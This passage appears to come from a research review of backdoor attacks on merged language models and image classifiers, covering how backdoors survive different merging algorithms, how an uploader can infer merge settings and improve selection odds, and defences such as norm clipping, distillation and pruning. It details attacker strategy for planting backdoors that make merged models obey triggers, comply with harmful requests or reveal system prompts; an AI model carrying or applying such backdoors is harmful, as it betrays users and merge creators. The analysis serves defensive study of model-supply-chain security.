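A defence test in the same paper gives a rough idea of where that point lies. Norm clipping shortens any task vector that exceeds a maximum length, which has the same effect on it as lowering its coefficient. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.3 percent to 80 percent with a maximum length of 1.5, to 40.5 percent with 1.0, and to 0 with 0.5.

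Since clipping at 1.5 already weakened the backdoor, the malicious task vector was probably longer than that. Clipping at 1.0 would then have left less than two thirds of it, equivalent to a coefficient below 0.2, and clipping at 0.5 less than a third, equivalent to a coefficient below 0.1. This assumes that each task vector was clipped as a whole rather than layer by layer. The result at a coefficient of exactly 0.1 is uncertain because the vector's original length is unknown. But the backdoor clearly needs a minimum coefficient, so it is robust only within a range that the attacker has to guess correctly.

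The image attack in *BadMerging* is different because its trigger exploits a weakness in the base model and can work even at a coefficient of 0. Its training also covers a wider range of mixtures, in which the attacker's features make up 10 to 100 percent. The low success rate at a coefficient of 0.1 in *Backdoor Vectors* is weak evidence about the coefficient's effect, because that merge also contained nine clean models for the attacked task.

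### The merging algorithm: image classifiers

The table shows attack success rates (%) from *BadMerging*, with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task. Surgery adds a small module to a model merged with AdaMerging to correct shifts in the model's features.

| Merging algorithm | BadNets, on-task | Trigger found on the base model, without backdoor training, on-task | Full attack, on-task | Full attack, off-task |
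|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 4.99 | 18.2 | 98.14 | 96.28 |
| TIES | 1.98 | 52.27 | 99.26 | 90.26 |
| RegMean | 1.2 | 42.17 | 96.71 | 89.21 |
| AdaMerging | 3.77 | 23.22 | 99.48 | 95.03 |
| Surgery | 1.26 | 11.47 | 99.15 | 90.75 |

The full attack varies by less than 3 points on-task and about 7 points off-task, partly because its two halves respond differently to the merging algorithm. BadNets, which relies entirely on what the attacker trained into the model, does best under Task Arithmetic, while the trigger without backdoor training does best under TIES and RegMean. Zhang and colleagues explain that TIES and RegMean produce merged models closer to the base model. These models therefore retain less of the attacker's training but more of the weakness that the trigger exploits.

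This can't be the whole explanation, because under Surgery neither half works well alone, yet the full attack succeeds 99.15 percent of the time. The threshold effect suggested for Task Arithmetic probably occurs here too.

With CIFAR100 as the attacker's task, RegMean gave the lowest off-task success rate for all five target classes tested, but the rate was still 92.88 percent for the stop sign and above 97 percent for three of the others. The attacker can choose the training task but not the merging algorithm, and the task mattered about as much. The off-task rate under RegMean rose from 89.21 to 95.8 percent when the attacker trained on ImageNet100 instead of CIFAR100.

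### The merging algorithm: language models

*RogueMerge* tests six algorithms with their default settings in MergeKit, a software package for merging models. The table shows success rates in percent on prompt types the attacker had not trained on. The last two columns show how often the merged model complied with harmful requests, with and without a malicious model in the merge.

| Merging algorithm | What it does with the task vectors | Backdoor | Harmful requests, clean merge | Harmful requests, malicious merge |
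|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | Adds them, each multiplied by a coefficient | 99 | 18.3 | 67.7 |
| DELLA | Drops changes at random, small ones more often, and enlarges the rest | 100 | 20.3 | 61.3 |
| DARE | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest | 96.3 | 26.7 | 66.3 |
| Model Breadcrumbs | Removes the largest and smallest changes | 98.3 | 32 | 72.3 |
| AIM | Rescales the change to each weight, using the models' activations | 99 | 33 | 71.7 |
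| TIES | Removes small changes and those that conflict with the prevailing direction | 99.3 | 36.3 | 72.3 |

On familiar types of prompt, the backdoor worked every time under all six. Yet the attacker had prepared only for a plain weighted sum. To see why that can be enough, suppose an algorithm multiplies the attacker's change to each weight by a factor $m$, which is 0 if it removes the change. The attacker's contribution to the merged model is then

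$$\lambda \, m \odot \Delta_{\text{att}} = \lambda \, \Delta_{\text{att}} + \lambda \, (m - 1) \odot \Delta_{\text{att}}$$

where $\odot$ means that each change is multiplied by its own factor. The attacker prepared for $\lambda \, \Delta_{\text{att}}$. The remaining term is a disturbance, like the one from the partners, and the training in *RogueMerge* makes the backdoor less sensitive to disturbances in general.

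DARE, the simplest case, randomly drops 20 percent of the changes under the settings used in *Merge Hijacking* and divides the rest by 0.8, so each change keeps its original size on average. This adds a disturbance half as long as the attacker's scaled task vector, but in a random direction, and random disturbances have very little effect in a space with so many dimensions.

TIES removes the attacker's change to a weight when the other models' combined change is larger and in the opposite direction. Suppose four models change a weight by independent, normally distributed amounts of similar typical size. TIES then keeps any given model's change about two thirds of the time, and more often when that change is large. It also divides by the number of models that agree on the direction instead of by all four, which makes the remaining changes larger. So most of the malicious task vector is likely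 to survive, even though the attacker can't predict whether any particular change will.

Zhang and colleagues' more general explanation is that all these algorithms preserve the parts of the weights that matter for the model's functions, and that their attack relies on those parts. This is plausible, since merge creators would not use an algorithm that destroyed the skills they wanted to combine. But the researchers don't measure which weights the backdoor relies on. Preserving skills also isn't enough for an attack to work, because the backdoor from plain fine-tuning failed completely under all four algorithms they tested it on.

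Zhang and colleagues regard DELLA as an exception. It ranks the changes within each row of a weight matrix and is more likely to drop those that are small for their row. On harmful requests similar to the attacker's training data, their attack succeeded 54 percent of the time under DELLA, 76 percent under Task Arithmetic and 92 percent under TIES. The backdoor, however, succeeded every time under DELLA. Zhang and colleagues think DELLA discards critical components of some attacks, but they do not test this explanation. If it is right, an attack that depends on many small changes would lose more under DELLA than one that depends on a few large ones.

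The merges for this attack also include a partner trained to refuse harmful requests, and the table suggests that some algorithms preserve its refusals better than others. The clean merges complied least often under Task Arithmetic and DELLA, and the malicious merges also complied less often under these two than under Model Breadcrumbs, AIM or TIES. An algorithm can thus make the attack harder by preserving more of a partner's training, even if it removes nothing from the attacker's model. This doesn't explain why the attack was less successful under DELLA than under Task Arithmetic, even though Task Arithmetic's clean merge complied slightly less often.

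In the main test of *Merge Hijacking*, the backdoor's success rate was lowest under Model Breadcrumbs, at about 92 percent, compared with 100 percent under Task Arithmetic. This is possibly because the attack amplifies large weight changes and Model Breadcrumbs removes the largest ones. The success rate was 95 to 97 percent under DELLA, which resembles the second step of the attack.

The algorithm makes a much bigger difference to attacks that barely survive merging. When Zhang and colleagues tested LoBAM on language models, its backdoor worked on 25.3 percent of unfamiliar types of prompt under AIM and 73.7 percent under DELLA. Yin and colleagues carried out the *BadMerging* attack with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and in one set of image tasks it succeeded 10.2 percent of the time under AdaMerging and 65.7 percent under TIES. So an attacker with a weak backdoor who knew the algorithm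 could prepare for it or decide that the attack was not worth attempting.

The effect of an algorithm can also depend on the other choices in a merge. LoBAM's weaker results under AdaMerging came from merges whose partners had used full fine-tuning on the largest CLIP model. Its success rate rose above 98 percent when the partners used LoRA as well, and was above 97 percent on the two smaller CLIP models. A test that changes only the algorithm could therefore be misleading about how much the algorithm matters.

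### A different base checkpoint

Suppose the attacker fine-tunes a model from base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, but the merge creator builds on a further-trained version, $\theta_{\text{base}} + D$. The uploaded model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{att}}$. When the merge creator subtracts the newer base from it, the result is $\Delta_{\text{att}} - D$, so the merged model without the partners is

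$$\theta_{\text{base}} + D + \lambda(\Delta_{\text{att}} - D) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \, \Delta_{\text{att}} + (1 - \lambda) D$$

With a coefficient of 0.3, the merged model contains the malicious changes at the expected strength, plus 70 percent of the difference between the two checkpoints. This difference is another disturbance unknown to the attacker, and its size depends on how much further the newer checkpoint was trained.

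Zhang and colleagues tested one such mismatch by merging a malicious model prepared for the original LLaMA-3-8B with partner models trained from AstroLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-3-8B with additional pre-training. Under Task Arithmetic, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.3 percent with matching checkpoints to 84.3 percent. The success rate of the attack that makes the model comply with harmful requests rose from 69.8 to 71.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the backdoor's greater sensitivity to changes in the weights.

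A backdoor that works on 84.3 percent of prompts is still dangerous, so uncertainty about the checkpoint gave little protection here. But the test covered only one pair of checkpoints and one merging algorithm. A checkpoint with much more additional training could disturb the backdoor more, and it might also make the honest models harder to combine with the new base. The results do not include the merged model's performance on its ordinary tasks, so we cannot tell whether a merge creator would have kept it.

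Even an attacker who knows the exact checkpoint can get a success rate below 84.3 percent. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on other base models with matching checkpoints, the backdoor worked on every prompt with Granite3.3-8B but on only 79.2 percent with Qwen3. The merge creator's choice of base model can matter more than whether the attacker has the right version of it.

For image classifiers, *BadMerging* reports similar results with MetaCLIP, a model like CLIP but with different pre-training. The attacker still had the right base model, so this did not test a mismatch. A mismatch could hurt the image attack in a way that it would not hurt the language-model backdoors, because the image trigger exploits a weakness in one particular base model. If the other base model did not have that weakness, the attack would have to rely on what the attacker trained into the upload. Testing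 a trigger found using CLIP against a MetaCLIP merge would show how much the two models share such weaknesses.

### Methods missing from these tests

The experiments described here do not include three ways of merging that would put the attacker's changes into the merged model differently.

**Spherical interpolation** combines two models by moving along an arc between their weights instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the result at position $t$ is

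$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, w_1 + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, w_2$$

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance from the base model, so the angle between two models with the same base is small, and spherical interpolation (SLERP) gives close to an ordinary weighted average. At the halfway point, the attacker's coefficient would be about 0.5, which is above the range *RogueMerge* tested. A higher coefficient should help the attacker. If the backdoor failed at 0.5, the attacker would have to worry about coefficients that are too high as well as too low.

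**Stacking layers** builds a model from whole layers of different models, so the attacker's coefficient is 1 in some layers and 0 in others. If the backdoor depends on changes in two layers acting together, a stack that includes only one of those layers may remove it, while a stack with both may keep it at full strength. Some stacks also repeat layers, so that a layer receives input it never received in training. Training on blended image features doesn't prepare a backdoor for stacking, and neither does training with a single coefficient for all layers. If backdoors survived most stacks, the claim that they work whatever the merge would be much better supported. If they usually failed, not knowing the merge method would be a real obstacle for the attacker.

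**Repeated merging** uses a merged model as an ingredient in another merge. If both merge creators choose a coefficient of 0.3, the original upload ends up with 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. After three rounds of averaging two models, it has 0.125. Very low coefficients can therefore arise without anyone choosing them, which weakens the argument that values near 0.1 are rare. The clipping results suggest that a language-model backdoor disappears once its coefficient falls low enough, but they don't show how many rounds of merging that takes. If the backdoor usually disappeared in the second merge, the high success rates would apply mainly to merges that use the malicious upload directly. A backdoor that survived several rounds could spread to models whose creators had never heard of that upload.

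## How people merge models in practice, and what an uploader can infer

Researchers who test backdoors in merged models set up the merges themselves, but an uploader on an open platform has to guess how others will merge the model. Published recipes, model cards (the pages that describe models) and leaderboards help the uploader guess several details of the merge, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone will pick the malicious model.

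### How common merging is

Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's ancestry from samples of its weights. It is hard to tell how many are merges, because the platform mostly relies on uploaders to declare which models they started from. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) reported in *Arcee's MergeKit* that people had merged thousands of models with their software. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models, including which ones were merges, but left merges out of their analysis of family resemblance because a model with several parents doesn't fit a family tree.

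*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped Hugging Face models whose parents were documented and found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Yet the most often repeated results on backdoors that survive merging come from image classifiers. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most popular versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were for some time merges made by enthusiasts. But image generators differ greatly from the CLIP classifiers in *BadMerging*, so the language-model experiments are closer to what most merge creators do today.

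Merges probably make up a small share of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 percent of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 percent to models with continued pre-training, and 4 percent to quantized models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. These were the three largest types of derived model, so merges account for at most about 4 percent if the study counted them separately. However, Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had on average 30 percent more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent.

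Some merged models are merged again. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (2024) used model cards to reconstruct long sequences of community merges, each building on earlier ones. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 5 percent of language models were at least five steps from the original foundation model, but a step could also be fine-tuning or quantization, so it is less clear how often repeated merging happens.

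### What published recipes look like

A merge creator who uses MergeKit writes a short text file, or recipe, that lists the models, the algorithm and its settings. Goddard and colleagues chose this format to make recipes easy to share and adapt. An uploader can therefore study real recipes, although those researchers publish may not be typical.

*Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) contains two recipes for merging the researchers' own fine-tuned model with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a public reasoning model. The first gives the public model a weight of 0.2 and the researchers' model 0.6, and the second swaps them. With both recipes, MergeKit normalises the weights to add up to 1, so they become 0.25 and 0.75.

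Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took twelve public fine-tuned checkpoints for each of four base models and merged them in groups of two to twelve. They ran an experiment rather than surveying other people's merges, but they did not select the checkpoints to have clearly separate skills. The table compares these settings with the range of 0.25 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues call common in practice in *RogueMerge*.

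| Merge | Number of models | Algorithm | Coefficient for each model | Compared with 0.25 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, Japanese mathematics model | 3 | DARE combined with TIES | Roughly 0.6 | Above |
| *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs*, first recipe | 2 | DARE with a weighted sum | 0.25 for the public model, 0.75 for the researchers' own | Public model at the lower edge |
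| *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs*, second recipe | 2 | DARE with a weighted sum | 0.75 for the public model, 0.25 for the researchers' own | Public model above |
| Hitit and colleagues, Task Arithmetic | 2 to 12 | Task Arithmetic | 1.0 | Above |
| Hitit and colleagues, TIES | 2 to 12 | TIES | 0.1 divided by the number of models | Below |

Only one of the five rows gives a public model a coefficient within the range, and that coefficient is at the very edge. Five rows can't show what most merge creators do, and Zhang and colleagues' range does include 0.3, which researchers often use with Task Arithmetic. But they cite no source for calling the range common, and an attacker who relied on it would have been wrong about most of these merges.

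Underestimating the coefficient might not hurt the attacker much, because a higher coefficient leaves more of the malicious changes in the merged model. But in the merges by Akiba and colleagues and by Hitit and colleagues, the partner models' coefficients were also high, and high partner coefficients weakened the backdoor in *RogueMerge*. Zhang and colleagues did not test merges where all coefficients are 0.6 or 1.0.

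The very low coefficients under TIES would probably defeat a language-model backdoor that relies entirely on the attacker's changes. But the models merged with them performed only about as well as the base model, so a merge creator would have little reason to use them outside an experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also write that merges of three to five tasks reflect common practice, again without citing a source. The examples suggest that merges of two models are common too. Both recipes in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs* combine two models, and Goddard and colleagues' demonstration merges the medical model Meditron-7B with the chat version of Llama2-7B. An attacker has less to guess about a merge when it involves only one other model.

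The first recipe with the DeepSeek model shows that a setting other than the coefficient can matter. It keeps only 30 percent of the public model's changes, chosen at random, and enlarges them to compensate. If $p$ is the share of changes that DARE drops, the random disturbance this adds is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

times as long as the model's scaled task vector. Dropping 70 percent makes the disturbance about 1.5 times as long as that vector, compared with half as long in the tests of *Merge Hijacking*. Random disturbances do little harm to a backdoor for their size, but an attacker who had looked only at laboratory settings would have underestimated this one by a factor of three.

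### How an uploader can narrow the unknowns

The base model is the easiest of these unknowns, because a merge normally combines models with the same base. Almost everyone who selects a fine-tune of Mistral-7B will be merging it with other Mistral-7B models. The attacker only has to know which base model is popular enough to attract many merge creators, not which one a given creator will use. *MERGE³* (2025), which presents a method for finding good merge settings on consumer hardware, used 27 public models that all descend from Mistral-7B and describes this choice as common practice in the community.

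An attacker may still be unsure which exact checkpoint the other models in a merge were built on. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced the ancestry of 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, had the most connections. A backdoor prepared for the base model might therefore be merged with models that other people built on the instruction-following version.

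The merging algorithm is harder for an uploader to predict, because researchers disagree about which is best. Hitit and colleagues found that only Task Arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, and usually by less than one percentage point. In Goddard and colleagues' medical example, spherical interpolation performed best, while Akiba and colleagues preferred DARE combined with TIES. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), a study of merging models for different languages, found that no method was best in every case and recommends choosing one for each language and model. But MergeKit offers a limited number of algorithms, and backdoors designed for merging worked under most of the algorithms researchers have tried.

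People who don't want to tune the settings copy them. Accounts differ on whether MergeKit supplies defaults. Akiba and colleagues say it had none for the methods they needed, so they took values from a widely used online guide. *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (2025) used the values recommended by each method's inventors where these existed, and otherwise the defaults recommended by MergeKit's developers. MergeKit's graphical interface also offers example recipes. In each case, an uploader can read the same numbers as the merge creator.

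However, copied settings don't always work well. When Akiba and colleagues tested them, the merged model solved only 4.4 percent of Japanese mathematics problems with TIES and 35.2 percent with DARE and TIES combined, compared with 52 percent after a systematic search for better settings. A merge creator who sees such a difference has good reason to search, and the coefficients then depend on test results that the uploader doesn't have.

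*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two main ways of searching for merge settings. Evolutionary algorithms repeatedly vary the best settings found so far. Bayesian optimisation uses earlier test results to estimate which settings are worth testing next, so it usually needs fewer tests. As these tools spread, an attacker will find it harder to predict the exact coefficient, though preparing for a broad range of coefficients could still work.

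A leaderboard can help an uploader guess which models theirs will be merged with. Akiba and colleagues describe an experiment called Automerger, which repeatedly picked two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and merged them with spherical interpolation or with DARE and TIES. Each model in the top 20 therefore had a 1 in 10 chance of selection per merge, and one that stayed there for ten merges had a 65 percent chance of being used at least once. Its partner would be one of the other 19 models, which anyone could look up.

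An uploader can also use model cards to see which models people have merged before, and may later discover that someone has merged the malicious one. Fewer than 30 percent of Hugging Face models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues, but popular merging tools usually record the parents in the merged model's card automatically.

An uploader can also estimate the coefficient after the merge. *modelDNA* describes how to estimate the weights used in a merge from small samples of the parents' and the merged model's parameters. The researchers checked the method on merges whose MergeKit recipes were public. They designed it to establish where models come from, but an uploader could use it to find the malicious model's approximate weight. An uploader could also download the merged model and test the trigger on it. The results would come too late to change that merge, but they would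 give an attacker who uploads repeatedly some feedback for improving the next model. The difference from federated learning is therefore smaller on an open platform than it first appears. This feedback would be slow, however, and would come only from merges that people publish.

### A real merge: the Japanese mathematics model

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI wanted a language model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they merged three public models that they had selected by hand. One, shisa-gamma-7b-v1, was good at Japanese, while WizardMath-7B-V1.1 and Abel-7B-002 were good at mathematics in English. All three descend from Mistral-7B-v0.1. On a test of 250 Japanese problems, none of the three solved more than 30 percent, but the merged model solved 52 percent.

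For DARE and TIES, an evolutionary algorithm chose each model's weight and the share of its changes to keep. The search started with every setting at 0.5, tried 1,000 combinations, and scored each on 1,069 other mathematics problems that the team had translated into Japanese. The three models ended up with similar weights, roughly 0.6 each, which added up to nearly 2. Akiba and colleagues take this to mean that amplifying the models' contributions worked better than averaging them.

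Suppose one of the two mathematics models had contained a backdoor. Its uploader would have known the base model and could have expected a merge with a model for some other skill, perhaps another language. The uploader could also have found both DARE and TIES in a list of MergeKit's methods. The final weights came from a search on private translations, so the uploader couldn't have known them. An attack prepared for the whole range from 0 to 1 would still have covered them, but one prepared only for 0.25 to 0.4 would not have.

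The size of the Japanese model's changes would have been harder to foresee. Its developers had started from a version of Mistral-7B further trained on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Akiba and colleagues suggest that this is why the search kept an unusually large share of that model's changes. Such a partner probably has a much longer task vector than the partners in *RogueMerge*, so it could disturb a backdoor more. In the closest published tests, with AstroLLaMA partners in *RogueMerge* and published mathematics models in *Merge Hijacking*, the backdoors worked less well than usual.

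Akiba and colleagues then stacked layers of the merged model with layers of the original Japanese model, which raised the score to 55.2 percent. If an attacker had uploaded the mathematics model, the final model would have contained entire layers with none of the malicious changes. If the attacker had uploaded the Japanese model instead, the malicious changes would have entered the final model twice, once at a weight of about 0.6 and once at full strength. Which of the three models the attacker had uploaded could therefore have mattered more than whether the attacker knew the exact weights in the first merge.

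In another test, the team added up to eight models that had nothing to do with Japanese or mathematics. They normalised the weights for this test, so the average weight with eleven models was only 0.09. The score fell from 50 percent with the original three models to 40.8 percent with all eleven. If the search had excluded the irrelevant models, the score should have stayed close to 50 percent, so at least some of them probably kept a noticeable weight. So a search for good settings doesn't reliably remove a useless model, though it may give it a low coefficient.

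### Merges inside one organisation

Hitit and colleagues note that organisations often accumulate dozens of fine-tuned checkpoints for different purposes, and they see merging as a way to reuse them. If a company merges only checkpoints it fine-tuned itself, an anonymous uploader's model has no chance of being selected. The threat then comes from employees, poisoned training data or a base model that was already compromised.

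An insider might know most of what an outsider doesn't, including the partner models, the usual coefficients and the date of the merge. Some insiders could even test a backdoor on the finished model. A company therefore can't expect much protection from gaps in an insider's knowledge, and has to rely on controlling who can alter its models.

Many merges fall in between. The recipes in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs* combine one in-house model with one public model from a well-known developer. An attacker could get a backdoored model into such a merge only by compromising that developer or by persuading the merge creator to use a less familiar model. Public statistics cover this kind of merging poorly, because companies don't have to publish the result. Horwitz and colleagues believe private collections contain many more models than public ones do.

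### Who uses community merges

The harm from a backdoored merge also depends on who uses the merged model and for what. Goddard and colleagues list several merged models that perform competitively in specialised fields, including the biomedical model BioMistral and a version of Mistral 7B that the company OpenPipe optimised for further fine-tuning. Akiba and colleagues describe a community of researchers, hackers and hobbyists who merge models, and expect that governments and large institutions might use merging to build cheap prototypes.

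These accounts show that merging isn't only a hobby, but they don't show how many merged models are used in products that handle sensitive work. Download counts don't show this either, because a curious user and a company that serves thousands of customers may each download a model once. Zhang and colleagues claim that merged models consistently top the Open LLM Leaderboard, citing a 2024 observation by Akiba and colleagues. But a model can do well on the leaderboard's tests without anyone relying on it.

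Even a backdoor that works on every prompt with the trigger is harmless unless people use the merged model and someone puts the trigger into its input. If the model is a public chatbot, the attacker can type the trigger. If a hospital uses the model internally, the attacker needs another route, such as a document that staff will ask the model to summarise.

### The chance of selection

To see how much the chance of selection matters, take an invented example in which a given merge has a 1 percent chance of including the malicious model. Of the merges that do include it, 80 percent use settings that the attacker prepared for, and the backdoor works in 95 percent of those. If it never works under other settings, the chance that a given merge ends up with a working backdoor is

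$$0.01 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.0076,$$

or 0.76 percent. Perfect knowledge of the settings would raise this only to 0.95 percent, whereas doubling the chance of selection would raise it to 1.52 percent. With these numbers, an attacker should put more effort into getting the model selected than into finding out how people will merge it.

The true figure could be far higher or lower than 1 percent, which is not an estimate. Hugging Face was gaining more than 100,000 models a month when Horwitz and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, so the average upload has a negligible chance of entering any particular merge. But merge creators don't choose at random, and some have few candidates. When Akiba and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger models of 13 billion parameters, they found so few suitable source models that they could use only two. They also reused the same Japanese model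 to build a model that answers questions about pictures. A good model for a rare skill may therefore be an obvious choice for a merge.

An attacker can exploit this by choosing which ordinary skill to offer. In *RogueMerge*, the attack worked almost equally well when the malicious model's declared purpose was medicine or multilingual questions instead of following instructions. The backdoored upload also scored 232 percent of the base model's level on its ordinary task, slightly above the clean version's 226 percent, so quality tests would not have deterred a merge creator.

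A low chance per merge can still add up to a considerable risk across many merges. If each merge independently has a 0.76 percent chance of producing a model with a working backdoor, 100 merges have a 53 percent chance of producing at least one, and 1,000 merges would produce 7.6 on average. Uploading more malicious models also raises the risk. If ten uploads each have an independent 1 percent chance of being selected for a merge, about 9.6 percent of merges would include at least one.

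However, real merges are not independent. If people choose models from the same leaderboard or copy one another's recipes, a popular malicious model could enter many merges, while an unnoticed one would enter none. The average number of affected merges could be the same as with independent choices, but the outcome for any one attacker would be much harder to predict.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

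The attack success rates in the published experiments come from malicious models that researchers built themselves. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Japanese mathematics model, which is a harmless merge rather than a real attack. The experiments show that such an attack is feasible, but they can't establish whether anyone has carried one out, or how often.

A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that no backdoored model has been merged. A merge creator who doesn't know the trigger may never see the backdoor activate, and a user who gets one strange answer might take it for an ordinary error. Even after someone discovers a malicious model, finding all the merges that contain it can be difficult. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models that were listed as the source of other models, and 1,612 of these were no longer on Hugging Face. Deleting a malicious upload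 would likewise leave the models derived from it in place.

Researchers disagree about how well documented the remaining models are. Horwitz and colleagues say that over 60 percent have no model card, while Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67 percent of the models in their data. Automatically generated cards, which Laufer and colleagues found to be increasingly common, may explain part of the difference. Such a card can still be useful if it lists the parents of a merge, but merge creators don't have to keep that list or make it accurate.

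Tracing models by their weights avoids this reliance on documentation. *modelDNA* is deliberately designed to be cautious, on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed connection. That makes sense for settling disputes about where a model came from, but someone searching for every merge that contains a known malicious model would accept some false alarms to miss fewer cases.

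## Whether the merge creator can exploit choices the attacker cannot foresee

After the attacker uploads the model, the merge creator can shrink its task vector, retrain it, add another model or change the merge settings, and the attacker can't respond. But the merge creator doesn't know the trigger, so they can't test whether a precaution has made the merged model safer. They can only measure how much it lowers ordinary performance.

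A merge creator who changes the algorithm as a precaution can unknowingly make the attack more successful. In *Backdoor Vectors*, researchers merged one malicious image classifier, built with the *BadMerging* attack, with nine clean ones for the same task. The attack succeeded on 27.3 percent of CIFAR100 images with the trigger under Task Arithmetic and on 58.2 percent under TIES. On ImageNet100, the same switch lowered the rate from 84.0 to 67.4 percent, though the TIES results there varied widely between runs.

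### Limiting the size of task vectors

Norm clipping, which shortens any task vector above a maximum length $c$, is a defence borrowed from federated learning:

$$\Delta' = \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right) \Delta$$

A length limit of 0.5 shrinks a task vector of length 2 to a quarter of its size, so a merging coefficient of 0.3 has the effect of 0.075. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues tested three limits against four attacks on language models. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate in percent, then the merged model's average performance as a percentage of the base model's. The success rates in the last row are averages of the separate rates for familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

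| Maximum length | Backdoor | Following injected instructions | Complying with harmful requests | Revealing the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.3 / 132 | 49 / 133 | 69.8 / 128 | 78 / 129 |
| 1.5 | 80 / 130 | 45.3 / 128 | 46.5 / 117 | 67.7 / 126 |
| 1.0 | 40.5 / 123 | 44 / 128 | 40.3 / 115 | 68.3 / 126 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 112 | 36.7 / 121 | 29.5 / 114 | 66 / 112 |
| Clean merge, no limit | 0 / 123 | 34 / 123 | 15 / 123 | 7 / 123 |

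Zhang and colleagues call the loss in score from clipping prohibitive. They measure it mainly from 132, the backdoored merge's score without clipping. The attacker had raised that score by also training the upload to keep simulated merges useful. A merge with a clean upload would have scored 123, the same as the backdoored merge with clipping at a limit of 1.0. Compared with that clean merge, clipping cut the backdoor's success rate to 40.5 percent without lowering the score, although a backdoor that works on two prompts in five is still dangerous.

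Removing the backdoor completely left the merged model with a score of 112, which is 11 points below the clean merge. The merge creator therefore loses almost half of the 23 points that merging added to the base model. A hospital might be more willing than a hobbyist to accept that loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test any limits between 0.5 and 1.0, where there may be a better compromise.

The researchers do not report how a clean merge performs under a limit. This is the most important figure for the argument, because a merge creator who doesn't know whether an upload is malicious has to apply the limit to every merge, including the clean ones. If a clean merge lost as many points as the backdoored merge did, it would score 114 under a limit of 1.0 and 103 under a limit of 0.5. At 103 there would be little reason to merge, and "prohibitive" would be a fair description. Clipping also shrinks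 the longest task vectors most, and these may well belong to honest models with a lot of training.

Clipping's effect on the other attacks varied. It seems to have weakened the injected-instruction attack, though Zhang and colleagues describe that attack as largely unaffected. The clean merge already followed injected instructions 34 percent of the time, and without clipping the attack added only 15 points. The strictest limit, which left performance just below the clean merge's, cut that to about 3 points, assuming clipping would not change the clean merge's own rate. The attack that reveals system prompts barely weakened under any limit, so a merge creator can't rely on clipping without knowing what the attacker wants.

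None of these attackers expected a limit. An attacker who expected one could try to fit the backdoor into a shorter task vector, and the system-prompt results suggest that some attacks don't need a long one.

### Cleaning the upload before the merge

A merge creator can also retrain a suspect model before merging it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the malicious model on clean instruction-following data, which lowered the backdoor's success rate in the merged model only from 99.3 to 98.3 percent. Further passes through the data did not help. Clean data never contain the trigger, so training on them does not target the model's response to it. The attacker had also trained the backdoor to withstand changes to the weights, and light fine-tuning is such a change. The same fine-tuning lowered compliance with harmful requests from 69.8 to 58.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful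 answers and instruction following depend on neighbouring parts of the weights, so clean instruction data affect both.

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, in this case LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller instruction-following model. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to 59.8 percent and lowered the merged model's performance only from 132 to 130. Clipping at 1.5 also left performance at 130, but the backdoor still worked on 80 percent of prompts. Distillation is therefore the better of the two defenses, provided the merge creator trusts the smaller model.

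Nobody has reported combining clipping with distillation. If distillation removed the same proportion of successes from a merge clipped at 1.0, the backdoor's success rate would fall from 40.5 to about 24 percent. The real rate could be lower, because both steps reduce the target text's margin over other outputs. It could also be higher, because the prompts on which the backdoor survives clipping may be the same ones on which it survives distillation.

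The researchers also tested pruning, a third kind of cleaning, on the attacks other than the backdoor. They removed the weights that seemed most responsible for the unwanted behaviour, with almost no loss of performance. The rate for system prompts fell from 78 to 37.3 percent, a larger drop than their phrase "only slightly" suggests, while the other two rates fell by 4 to 7 points. But they used examples of the attack to find those weights, and a merge creator who suspects nothing in particular doesn't have any.

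Cleaning before the merge also relies on the harmful behaviour already being present in the upload. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* describes a single malicious model whose backdoor becomes active only after someone merges it with other models. Before the merge, the model refuses harmful requests even when the trigger is present. The researchers therefore recommend auditing models before and after a merge, although some scanners missed adapted attacks.

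### Subtracting a known backdoor

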